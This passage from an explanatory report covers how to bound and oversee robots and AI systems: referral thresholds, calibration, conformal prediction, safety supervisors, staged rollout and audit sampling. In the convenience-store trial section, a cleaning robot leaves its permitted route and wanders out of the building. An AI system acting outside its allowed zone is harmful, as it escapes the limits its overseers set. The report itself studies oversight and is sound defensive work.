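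Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the written procedures and poor data rather than to the model's reasoning. If that is right, Amazon would gain more from better procedures than from a better model. A second AI agent now drafts new procedures from documents and interviews, and human experts correct the drafts until Eluna's results agree with theirs often enough. Eluna cannot widen its own limits, but software helps write them, so much depends on how carefully the experts read the drafts.

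### What happened when a factory removed its constraints

In a factory, some of the most important limits are physical arrangements that nobody has written down. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of robot arms at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The arms were controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They had to take a transparent accessory bag from a pile and fit it beside the main product in a box so that the lid could close flat.

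The team first made the job easier in three ways. Each bag's contents lay to one side, leaving an empty part for the gripper to hold. The bags lay where an arm could grasp them without moving them first, and the bin held fewer of them. The first round of training used 693 demonstrations with all three constraints in place. The second added 199 with awkwardly placed bags, and the third added 1,401 with dense piles and scrambled contents. The robot had to succeed in at least 70% of test attempts before the team moved on to the next round.

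After the third round, the team tested the robot on bins of 30 bags, and its success rates fell short of expectations. In the two trials with all three constraints removed, the published breakdown of failures fits 13 failures per bin, or a success rate of about 57%. It would also fit 26, which would mean the robot nearly always failed. The success rate therefore seems to have fallen well below its earlier level of at least 70%, even though the robot had by then learned from far more data.

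In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. Scrambled contents and crowded bins would plausibly cause both kinds of failure.

Even in these trials, the robot had some help. Fixtures held the box and bin still, extra panels controlled the lighting, and the bag was taken out of the bin after every attempt, successful or not. A limits sheet should list each of these conditions until someone has tested the robot without it. The 70% result is weak evidence of how the robot would handle a bin of scrambled bags, as is the 57% result for a box that can slide.

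### Six humanoids in a Shanghai shop

In a shop, many conditions vary at the same time. On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot ran six humanoid robots for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers. The robots greeted people, made coffee, heated food, fetched goods, restocked shelves and cleared tables. In Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), AgiBot vice president Ren Guanghui says that shops are harder than factories partly because the tasks interfere with one another. For example, a robot restocking a shelf may block the place where customers collect their orders. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), visitors also deliberately put obstacles in the robots' way and shook a container while a robot was trying to pick up food.

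Four of the six robots passed AgiBot's assessment. The restocking robot failed because it acted too slowly to keep up with the shop. The cleaning robot left its planned route and wandered out of the building, which TechSpot links to a full rubbish bin during the night shift. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026) that no human shop manager was present that night. Leaving the permitted zone is the more serious failure for a bounded machine. A boundary that did not depend on the robot's own navigation could have stopped it at the door.

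The trial also shows how easily people can mistake a robot's initiative for choosing its own goals. 紫牛新闻's first-day report, *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难，被全网围观的便利店“硅基打工人”咋样了？* (2026), describes a robot that detected gaps on the shelves and started restocking without a prompt. Restocking was already its job, so the robot chose only when to do it.

The published results support only modest conclusions about reliability. AgiBot counted 1,730 completed tasks, but 683, about 40%, were customer greetings, and without a count of failed tasks, the success rate cannot be calculated. Ren told Gasgoo that the company tracked how often people took over, but TechSpot notes that the account of 24 hours of continuous work does not specify whether the robots had human help.

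In June, AGIBOT (2026) had reported a much more impressive result from a more controlled setting, a tablet computer production line. Its robots performed 64,828 tasks with a 99.99% success rate, which would mean about six failures in six days. The statement includes no definition of success and no figure for how often people stepped in. The factory and shop results therefore cannot show how much less reliable the robots were in the shop, although two failed assessments out of six suggest that the difference was considerable.

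### Why the safety layer is separate

Collision avoidance and emergency stops usually belong to a safety layer that works independently of the software that plans the job. Planning software balances speed against other aims, and a stop command should not be weighed against a delivery target. Engineers can also test a rule such as "cut the power if anything enters this zone" far more thoroughly than they can test an AI model. If the rule has its own sensors and circuits, one fault is less likely to disable both the planner and the brakes, and an update to the planner is less likely to affect the emergency stop.

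Negri gives several scenarios in which an AI-driven robot becomes dangerous although no part has broken. Workers might wear yellow vests when the training images included none. A change in lighting might lower the vision system's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. A warehouse might run 50 robots on a system designed for 20, which raises the delay before a robot reacts from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2.0 m/s, a robot travels 36 cm during the longer delay, before it begins to brake. These scenarios come from a hazard analysis rather than accident reports, but each is easy to imagine in a real warehouse.

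Negri proposes a safety supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. It would watch for unfamiliar images, failing sensors and slow responses, and could slow the robot before a full stop became necessary. The robot would have to acknowledge every safety command within 10 milliseconds, and the supervisor would resend the command up to three times if it did not. In March 2026 this was still a design, and Amazon had not yet scheduled its first pilot with ten robots. A supervisor that interprets images and predicts risk is harder to test than a simple stop, so the simple stop should remain as a fallback.

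Stopping a robot also carries risks. Negri lists a robot that cannot move as a hazard, and one that stops in front of a fire exit could block people's escape. A safety layer also does nothing about ordinary errors, since a robot can deliver the wrong shelf without coming near anyone.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. It must also have an emergency stop, but the manufacturer may use this only as a backup to other protection.

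Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely without watching constantly. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine or to move it to a safe position and state. These actions are available only if the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

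This is a narrower job than many remote operators do today. Someone who steers a robot arm from another city to finish a failed pick is correcting the robot's work, and the manufacturer would probably have to provide a separate remote-control mode for that.

The Regulation comes close to legally defining bounded autonomy for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

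## Choosing where a person checks the work

A machine can still make mistakes within its operating limits, as Eluna did on some of its tickets. A person can check for those mistakes before the machine acts, when its confidence is low, while it works, or after it finishes.

### Four places for a check

| Check | Delay | Labour | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
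| Approval before action | Every case waits | High, since a person sees every case | Bad plans and unsuitable inputs | Anything that goes wrong during the action | Few cases, time to spare, actions nobody can undo |
| Referral of doubtful cases | Only doubtful cases wait | Depends on the referral threshold | Errors the machine suspects | Confident errors | Many cases and good estimates of error |
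| Live monitoring with power to stop | None until someone stops the machine | High, unless software raises the alarm | Visible trouble that builds up gradually | Sudden failures, and bad results from normal-looking movements | Danger to people or goods, and a safe way to stop |
| Review after completion | None, unless the site holds finished work | Anything from a small sample to every case | Silent failures that show in the result | Hidden flaws, and harm already done | Errors that people can still repair |

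Approval takes the most labour at high volume. Approving 1,000 items at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. A monthly roster is a much better candidate for approval, since there is only one to approve and staff will soon make plans around it. A site can also check the inputs instead of the plan. Hudson and colleagues explain that the Amazon worker who screens items for damage feeds three robot cells, so the check takes a third of a person's time per robot. Screening cannot prevent a failure like that of the bagged soft toy, which was fine until the robot tried to insert it.

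Referral saves labour, but people check only the items the machine flags as possible errors. The lenient check described earlier missed 40 faults among the 970 items it passed, so a reviewer checking 100 of those items at random would expect to find about four. A site that relies on referral should therefore also review some finished work.

Live monitoring takes as much of a person's time on an uneventful day as on a bad one, so it makes sense to let software do some of it. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a detector that scores a robot's attempt at every moment and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The threshold varies during the task because the scores rise and fall even when the attempt is going well. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps its threshold constant because some real tasks vary so much in length that two attempts can be at quite different stages after the same amount of time.

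Reviewing work after it is finished need not slow the machine, but the review may come too late. A factory can avoid this by holding finished parts until someone has checked them, though this takes up storage space and slows deliveries.

### The referral rule

Whether a doubtful case is worth a person's time depends on the chance p that the machine is wrong, the share d of errors that the reviewer catches, the cost L of an error that gets through, and the cost R of a review.

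Releasing the case without review costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs R, plus (1 − d)pL for the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

R + (1 − d)pL < pL, which simplifies to p > R/(dL).

If a review costs $0.50 (R), a released error costs $20 (L) and the reviewer catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8), the threshold is 0.50/16, or 3.1%. A case with a 5% chance of error costs an average of $1.00 to release and $0.70 to review, so it should go to a person. A case with a 1% chance costs $0.20 to release and $0.54 to review, so it should be released without review. If correcting an error is expensive, the site should subtract that cost from L.

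| Situation | R | L | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.50 | $20 | 0.8 | 3.1% |
| Busy reviewers, so each review costs twice as much | $1.00 | $20 | 0.8 | 6.3% |
| Less accurate reviewers | $0.50 | $20 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Busy and less accurate reviewers | $1.00 | $20 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Errors ten times as costly | $0.50 | $200 | 0.8 | 0.3% |

A quick review also lowers the threshold. Plus One Robotics says its remote staff deal with a failed pick within five to six seconds. At $30 an hour, six seconds of labour costs $0.05, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. The true cost is higher because the company also pays staff while they wait for requests.

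The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct result to a wrong one. If they do so for a share f of correct results, the threshold becomes (R + fL)/((d + f)L). When f is 2%, the threshold rises from 3.1% to 5.5%.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that reviewers who aren't accurate enough can make a system worse. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day, and it is right 92.7% of the time on its own. When it referred doubtful days to simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With reviewers who were right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%. Reviewers broke even at about 93%, the software's own accuracy on the days it referred. Real reviewers would probably find some days harder than others, so a site should measure their accuracy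 on the referred cases.

Different mistakes can also need different thresholds. Yu and colleagues assume that missing a dangerously warm day is as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as three. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is then 1% when the software predicts a safe day and 33% when it predicts a warm one. The same reasoning applies in a warehouse, where a robot may crush a soft item if it mistakes it for a firm one, but the opposite mistake is usually less serious.

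### When reviewers have a queue

Suppose each review takes a minute, and every minute a case spends waiting or under review costs $0.05. A case that joins a queue of nine takes ten minutes to clear, which adds $0.50, doubles R and raises the threshold to 6.3%. The threshold is higher still if new cases keep arriving, because each of them also waits a minute longer.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this knock-on delay in its referral rule, so the software refers fewer cases as the queue grows. In a test on medical questions, allowing for the queue reduced costs when the experts could not keep up, but made no difference when they cleared every referral before the next question arrived.

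The same paper describes a problem with software that learns from its reviewers. The software receives correct answers only for the cases it refers to a person. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it stops referring those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore start with a pessimistic estimate and let the software refer fewer cases as evidence builds up. A random audit sample is a useful addition because it keeps supplying evidence about cases the software no longer refers.

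*Human-Assisted Robotic Picking Apparatus* (Avraham, 2022), a patent for warehouse robots, proposes lowering the confidence a robot needs to act alone when all its human helpers are busy. This keeps goods moving, but the robot then takes its biggest risks at the busiest times. That may be acceptable for cheap items such as socks. But if an error would cost $2,000, even a chance of error far below 1% justifies waiting for a person, despite the extra delay.

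### Calibration

The referral rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, cases given a 3% chance of error fail about 3% of the time. Staff can check calibration by grouping past cases by their estimated chance of error and counting the failures in each group.

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 cases in the 3% group turn out to be wrong, a true error rate of 6%. The software is overconfident, and it releases all 1,000 cases without review because its 3% estimate is just under the 3.1% threshold. Reviewing them would have saved $0.46 per case, or $460 in total.

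*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidence figures with a single number and leaves accuracy unchanged. The adjustment requires past cases with known answers. A low error threshold requires many of them, because 100 cases with a 1% chance of error would contain only about one failure.

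Software can rank cases well from safest to riskiest and still give inaccurate risk percentages. In the river study, a separate risk model ranked errors slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did, yet decisions based on it led to a higher loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews per day compared with 0.416. Yu and colleagues point out that the model had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 days of data. It sent 44% of days to review, while the simpler rule sent 31%.

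### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a machine's scores into a threshold with a stated guarantee, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The machine gives a set of answers it cannot rule out instead of a single answer.

Suppose an inspection system gives each part a probability of being sound and a probability of being faulty. To set the threshold:

1. Staff collect 99 parts whose true condition they know and which played no role in training the system.
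2. For each part, they subtract the probability that the system gave to the correct answer from 1. A high score means that the system did badly.
3. For a 90% guarantee, they multiply 0.9 by 100 (the number of parts plus one) and take the 90th lowest score. Say it is 0.70.
4. For each new part, the set includes every answer whose score is at most 0.70, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

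If the system gives a new part a 95% chance of being sound, the set contains only "sound" and the part can pass. If the chance is 60%, the set contains both answers and a person should check the part. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme for patients. The system releases a patient if the set contains only the low-risk answer, flags the patient as urgent if it contains only the high-risk one, and refers the patient if it contains both or neither.

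On average, the set is guaranteed to include the correct answer for at least 90% of new cases. If 50 of 1,000 parts are faulty, the guarantee allows 100 sets to be wrong, and all 50 faults could be among them, so the system could release every faulty part and still meet its target. Li and colleagues give the general formula. If a share π of cases are faults and the guarantee allows a share α of errors, the sets are certain to include "faulty" for only 1 − α/π of the faults, or for none if that is negative. About 23% of the lung cancer patients they studied had the event that the system was meant to predict, so a 90% guarantee ensured that the sets would include the event for only 56% of the patients who had it.

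A separate threshold for faults solves this problem but, by the same counting rule, requires at least 9 known faults for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the set always includes "faulty", so the system can't release anything. When Li and colleagues ran into this shortage, their separate thresholds sent nearly every patient back to human review.

Another method, conformal selection, limits the expected share of errors among the cases the machine selects, as *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) explains. That share is closer to what people at most sites want to know, which is how much of the released work is wrong. *ACS* (2025) mentions using conformal selection to release good answers from language models and send the rest to human experts.

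*FailureSpot* sets the threshold for its live alarms from successful attempts, so it can limit how often a successful attempt sets off an alarm. It gives no comparable guarantee about how many failures go unnoticed.

### How a changed environment breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The technical term is exchangeability, which *WATCH* (2025) defines as meaning that shuffling the old and new cases doesn't change their joint probabilities. A new supplier, a dirty lens or a faster conveyor can break this assumption.

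A change in the mix of cases alone can break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a set of test images so that some diagnoses became more common and others rarer. The guarantee no longer held, even though the images were the same. In a factory, the equivalent would be a bad batch that doubles the share of faulty parts.

The damage from a change in the data is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee set the thresholds on data from February to July 2020, aiming for 90% of the sets to contain the correct answer. On data from after July, that share fell from its level in those first months by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 points on another. Standard tests detected a change in the data on all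 eight tasks, so they did not separate harmless changes from disastrous ones. Tasks tended to fare worse if the software relied heavily on one piece of information, but there were exceptions, including the task that lost only 0.1 points.

A cautious response is to send unfamiliar cases to people. Yu and colleagues added such a rule to their Columbia River software and applied it to ten other river stations, where the software's error rate was between 34% and 83%. The rule marked every day at every station as unfamiliar, so people would have had to review everything. Full review was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A site in this position has effectively returned to manual work until it can recalibrate.

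Some methods adjust the threshold continuously. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes their guarantee as weaker because it applies on average over the whole stream of cases, so several cautious weeks could offset a week with many errors. These methods also need correct answers for recent cases, including released ones, which is another reason to keep an audit sample.

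### Robots that ask for help

An early example of a robot referring uncertain cases to a person comes from bin picking, in which a robot takes parts one at a time from a jumbled pile. Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues (2016) describe a system developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*. A two-armed Baxter robot identified a part, estimated its position and orientation, and calculated a confidence level for the match. If the confidence level was high enough, the robot went ahead. Otherwise it called a remote operator, who resolved the recognition problem on a screen.

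A companion paper, *Addressing Perception Uncertainty Induced Failure Modes in Robotic Bin-Picking* (2016), deals with bins that hold several kinds of part. The robot also called a person when it was too unsure of a part's position to plan how to separate it from its neighbours. If a part had shifted in the gripper, the robot corrected the placement without help, using small planned movements. Matching the remedy to the type of failure leaves people free for problems that only they can solve.

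Later work has mostly changed how the robot decides whether to ask for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a 2023 method that uses conformal prediction to narrow a robot's possible next actions. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks for help. Poor scores leave large sets of actions, so the robot asks too many questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reduces the number of requests by separating what the person wants from what the robot should do about it. If a person tells the robot to put a block in "the hole" and there are two, the robot first estimates which one the person probably means. The sets still contained the correct answer at a high rate.

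Robots still have trouble picking parts from bins. *Picking Bins Empty* (2026) tested an industrial arm on bins of 50 car parts. With the standard method, the robot could rescan the bin twice if it found no safe grasp, and the test ended when a recognition error left it stuck. In a factory, someone would then have had to step in.

### Automatic release of clinical laboratory results

Hospital laboratories use referral on a large scale. In autoverification, software checks each test result against a list of rules and releases it only if it passes them all. A specialist reviews the rest. The software doesn't estimate a chance of error, so the limits in the rules act as the referral threshold. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) gives the rules used at a Turkish university hospital.

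| Rule | Example of a result that goes to a specialist |
|---|---|
| Quality control | The analyser has just given a wrong reading on a control sample |
| Analyser warning | The sample has clotted |
| Sample quality | Burst red blood cells could distort the measurement |
| Measuring range | The concentration is too high for the analyser |
| Critical value | The patient may need urgent treatment |
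| Change since the last test | Potassium has changed by more than 14.4% within 90 days |
| Consistency | One component of bilirubin is higher than total bilirubin |
| Release range | The value is too far outside the normal range |

The limit for changes allows for natural variation in the patient and random error in the analyser. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate it as 1.96 × √2 × √(A² + B²), where A is the analyser's variation and B is the patient's, both in per cent. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old and the new result. For the thyroid hormone free T4, A is 7.0 and B is 7.7, so the limit is about 29%. For TSH, which varies much more within one person, it is about 62%. With the factor 1.96, about 5% of patients whose condition has not changed would exceed the limit by chance.

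At the Turkish hospital, the software released 71.1% of results without review, but it released every result from only 21% of tubes, because one tube usually provides several results. If each result had an independent 71.1% chance of passing, all the results from a five-result tube would pass only 18% of the time. Specialists still had to look at nearly four tubes in five, so 71.1% is an overestimate of the work they avoided. The median time to a result fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones. Gao and colleagues' system at a Beijing hospital released 75.2% of thyroid specimens, and 77.8% after they relaxed some limits that had proved too strict.

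Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, advise Croatian laboratories to validate the rules for automatic release in stages. Staff first test the rules on simulated results just below, exactly at and just above every limit, and on absurd values and missing data. They then compare the software's decisions with their own on real results before the software releases anything. The cases to study most closely are those that the software would release and a person would not. Rimac and colleagues also advise laboratories to have a way to stop automatic release at any moment, and to check the rules again at least once a year and whenever the rules or the analysis change.

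The comparison with real results can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. During the Turkish hospital's six-month validation, specialists noticed that unstable voltage and changes in the water supply were slightly shifting some salt measurements. The results were still within their limits, so the software kept approving them. The laboratory responded by narrowing the release ranges.

There is much less evidence about wrongly released results than about speed. Çinpolat could not calculate how many results were wrongly released, because the laboratory had not compared human and automatic decisions for every sample. In Beijing, two senior technologists reviewed 151 randomly chosen specimens that the software had passed during a trial and found no errors. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or roughly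 850 of the 43,224 specimens released over the next three months.

In *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) used 63,201 blood counts from a Thai hospital to measure how often automated checks would release results that needed a person's review. The hospital's rules caught 89% of the counts that needed review. Nearly 10% of the counts the rules would have released should have gone to a person, mostly because the analyser's breakdown of white blood cells differed too much from a manual count. A machine-learning model reduced that share to under 3% and would have released about 58% of all counts, compared with 35% under the rules. The model could therefore have reduced both review and errors at the hospital, but it has not yet been shown to work in another laboratory or to stay accurate over time.

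## Testing before release and sampling afterwards

Past records like the Thai blood counts can show that a machine is promising, but a site should also test it on current work before relying on it. Sites usually do this by giving the machine more responsibility in stages and agreeing beforehand which results would stop each stage.

### Five stages and what should stop them

| Stage | What happens | Results that should stop it |
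|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | People work as usual while checkers measure their errors, speed and cost | Checkers cannot agree on which results are right |
| Replay | The machine processes recorded cases, with no effect on real work | More errors than people make, overall or on any important kind of case; any dangerous error |
| Parallel run | The machine receives live cases and records what it would do, while people do the work | People are right in more of the disagreements than the machine; answers arrive too late; the machine proposes something outside its operating limits |
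| Small share | The machine handles perhaps 5% of the work, chosen at random | Any serious harm; clearly more errors than in the work people still do |
| Expansion | The share grows in steps | Errors rise with volume; people cannot keep up with referrals |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar sequence, with full release only after staff have tested the monitoring and the return to the old system. A site that has already moved its experienced workers elsewhere may be unable to return to it.

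The human baseline is easy to skip because people assume they already know how well workers do the job. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance from an international group of medicines inspectorates, would require an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which means measuring that process first. The draft received about 1,300 comments, and the European Union's medicines agency expected the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026).

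The human baseline should be measured on the same work the robot does. Hudson and colleagues compared Amazon's robots with people storing items on the same floor, because the mix of items and the fullness of the shelves affect speed. Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025), in *From Pixels to Shelf*, tested a supermarket-stocking robot in a mock shop but took the speed of human workers from earlier literature, and found people about ten times faster. A poor baseline probably doesn't account for a gap that large, but it could account for a 10% gap.

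Replay suits inspection because a photograph of a part stays the same whatever the machine decides. It suits robot movement much less well, because once a robot moves differently from the recording, the next recorded image no longer shows what the robot would have seen. The survey *Physical AI* describes a comparison of six versions of a robot program. Each version's success on the real robot had a correlation of only 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement) with how closely it copied recorded movements, but 0.92 with its success in a simulation made to look like the real scene.

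In a parallel run, often called shadow mode, staff should not see the machine's answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in Britain's National Health Service that hid the AI's output from radiologists, so it could not affect patients or influence the radiologists. Staff also make mistakes, so their answers are not a perfect standard. If the machine and the staff disagree on 40 of 1,000 cases, a third person should judge all 40 without knowing which answers came from the machine. That person should also judge a random sample of the other 960, because the machine and the staff may have made the same mistake.

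A parallel run, or shadow mode, can reveal faults that depend on live conditions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on software updates for robots in which 60% of the detected faults were found in isolated tests and 40% in shadow mode, though the split would differ for another set of faults. Instability in how the software retried failed actions appeared only in shadow mode, under live timing.

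When a robot arm plans a grasp but a human worker picks up the item, nobody learns whether the robot's grasp would have held. For physical systems, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends following the tests on recorded data with trials on real hardware, using harmless materials and an independent measurement of the result. It then recommends supervised runs with stop conditions fixed in advance, followed by tests with deliberate faults, such as a badly calibrated sensor, before the machine runs unattended for longer.

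Google's *Canarying Releases* gives a simple example of why it is safer to start a new version on a small share of the work. If the new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives but handles only 5% of all requests, it adds 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate. An effect that small is hard to see in the totals, so staff have to compare the machine's share of the work with the rest. Google also considers it risky to switch everything over and compare results before and after. If a warehouse introduced a robot in November and compared that month with October, the difference would reflect the Christmas rush as well as the robot. The trial should still include a busy period, because some faults appear only under heavy load.

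Splitting work at random between two methods takes some care, because each method can affect the other's results. When Hudson and colleagues compared two ways of choosing bins, they assigned whole bookcases to one method or the other, since assigning single items would have mixed both methods on the same shelves.

### How many trials are enough

A machine that has never failed in a trial may still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

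(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique was safe because a run of operations had no complications.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
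|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and many acceptance trials are likely to be far too short for that. A robot that damages about 0.24% of items, the rate Hudson and colleagues measured (244 in 100,000), has a 48% chance of damaging none in a 300-item trial. At 10,000 items a day, the same robot would damage about 24 items daily.

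A strict test can also reject good machines. A machine with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A longer test can allow some failures, since the upper limit also stays below 0.1% with one failure in about 4,700 trials or two in about 6,300. The site has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if a team keeps adding trials until the result looks good. Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results, and *Physical AI* cites one that reduced the number of robot trials by up to 32%.

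Weaker claims take much less testing to support. *CORE-RL* (2026) states that about 45 runs without a failure are needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

Comparing two machines can take hundreds of trials even when both fail often. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with ten trials, a measured success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials of a task before drawing conclusions about it. According to *Physical AI*, each machine needs about 356 trials to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

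Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a graded score. However, a graded score is only a proxy for success, so a robot that gets every item nearly into its bin could score well without storing any of them.

### When trials are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is independent of the others. If a robot shelves the same box 3,000 times in one afternoon, the results provide very little evidence about how it will perform with other boxes or on other days.

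A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each batch and ρ is the correlation between results in the same batch. Suppose the 3,000 clean trials came from 30 days with 100 trials each, and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 5.95, so the trials are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the upper limit is 0.6% instead of 0.1%. If all trials on the same day would have the same result, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the limit is about 10%.

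Published robot results often treat attempts as independent. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) does so in reporting a success rate of 79%, with a range of 65% to 88%, and acknowledges that this makes the range optimistic. *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, used 40 tasks with three versions of each. The researchers grouped the results by task when they compared models, and found no significant difference between first-attempt success rates of 50.0% and 47.5%.

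Repeating the same trial more often does little to solve this problem. It is usually better to test with more products, on more days and with more robots, and a company with several sites should test at more than one.

### The supermarket robot's two success rates

Peron and colleagues gave their robot 70 stocking tasks in the mock supermarket. Each task was to move cans or small boxes from a cart to a shelf, about ten on average, for a total of 724 operations. The robot succeeded with 98.3% of the objects but completed only 61 of the 70 tasks, or 87%.

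Both figures are correct, and they differ mostly because a ten-object task succeeds only if all ten objects are handled successfully. If each object had an independent 98.3% chance of success, a task would succeed 0.983¹⁰ = 84% of the time, so about 11 of the 70 tasks would fail. The actual number was 9. Fewer tasks fail when several errors occur in the same task, as sometimes happened here, and the researchers suspect network delays were the cause. The difference of two tasks could also be chance.

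Whether to measure success per object or per task depends on the consequences of a failure. Eight of the nine failed tasks were only partial failures, so the rate per object matters more to a shop that sends someone round in the morning to straighten a few cans. If every order must be complete before the shop opens, the rate per task matters more, and the shop should expect larger orders to fail more often. With 50 objects per task and the same success rate per object, only about 42% of tasks would succeed.

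Counting by task rather than by object also makes the robot appear to need help more often. One task required human intervention, after the robot lost sight of the printed marker it used to find its position. That is 1.4% of tasks but 0.14% of objects. The task success rate is also more uncertain, because it is based on 70 tasks rather than 724 operations. Its 95% range is roughly 77% to 93%.

### Audit samples after release

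A test before release covers only the conditions at the time, so people have to keep checking a random sample of finished work. Software should select the sample at random from all completed cases. Checking only the first ten items of each hour is not random sampling, and it may miss errors that become more common as a machine warms up or the shelves fill.

The sample size depends on what the site needs to find out. In the earlier cost example, automation stopped saving money when the machine's error rate reached 1.875%. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the site wants to show with 95% confidence that it is below 1.875%.

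| Items checked | Errors expected | Most errors that still show a rate below 1.875% | Chance of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| 800 | 8 | 8 | 59% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 27 | 95% |

At $0.50 a check, the sample of 2,000 costs $1,000. The machine in the example saves $175,000 a year on a million items, so the audit is well worth it. At the same rate per item, a site that handles only 5,000 items a year would save $875, so a sample this large would cost more than the machine saves in a year.

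Rare conditions need separate samples. If 1% of items are glass, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 glass items, and even if all 20 were correct, the upper limit on the error rate for glass would be 13.9%. PIC/S also wants enough test data for each subgroup to give a reliable result. The site could check an extra 300 glass items, but it should not simply add them to the main sample. Suppose people find 20 errors among 2,000 ordinary items and 30 among 300 glass ones. Pooling them gives an error rate of 2.2%. The correct rate for the whole warehouse weights each group by its share of the work, which gives 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.1%.

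Checkers should judge each item before they see the machine's verdict or its reasons. If the sample contains only items the machine passed, checkers soon learn to expect good ones, even when the verdict is hidden. Mixing in some flagged items and some with known faults keeps them attentive, and the known faults provide a running measure of how many faults checkers miss.

### Control charts

A control chart plots the error rate in each audit sample and marks how far it would normally vary by chance. For samples of n items and a usual error rate p, the limits are

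p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

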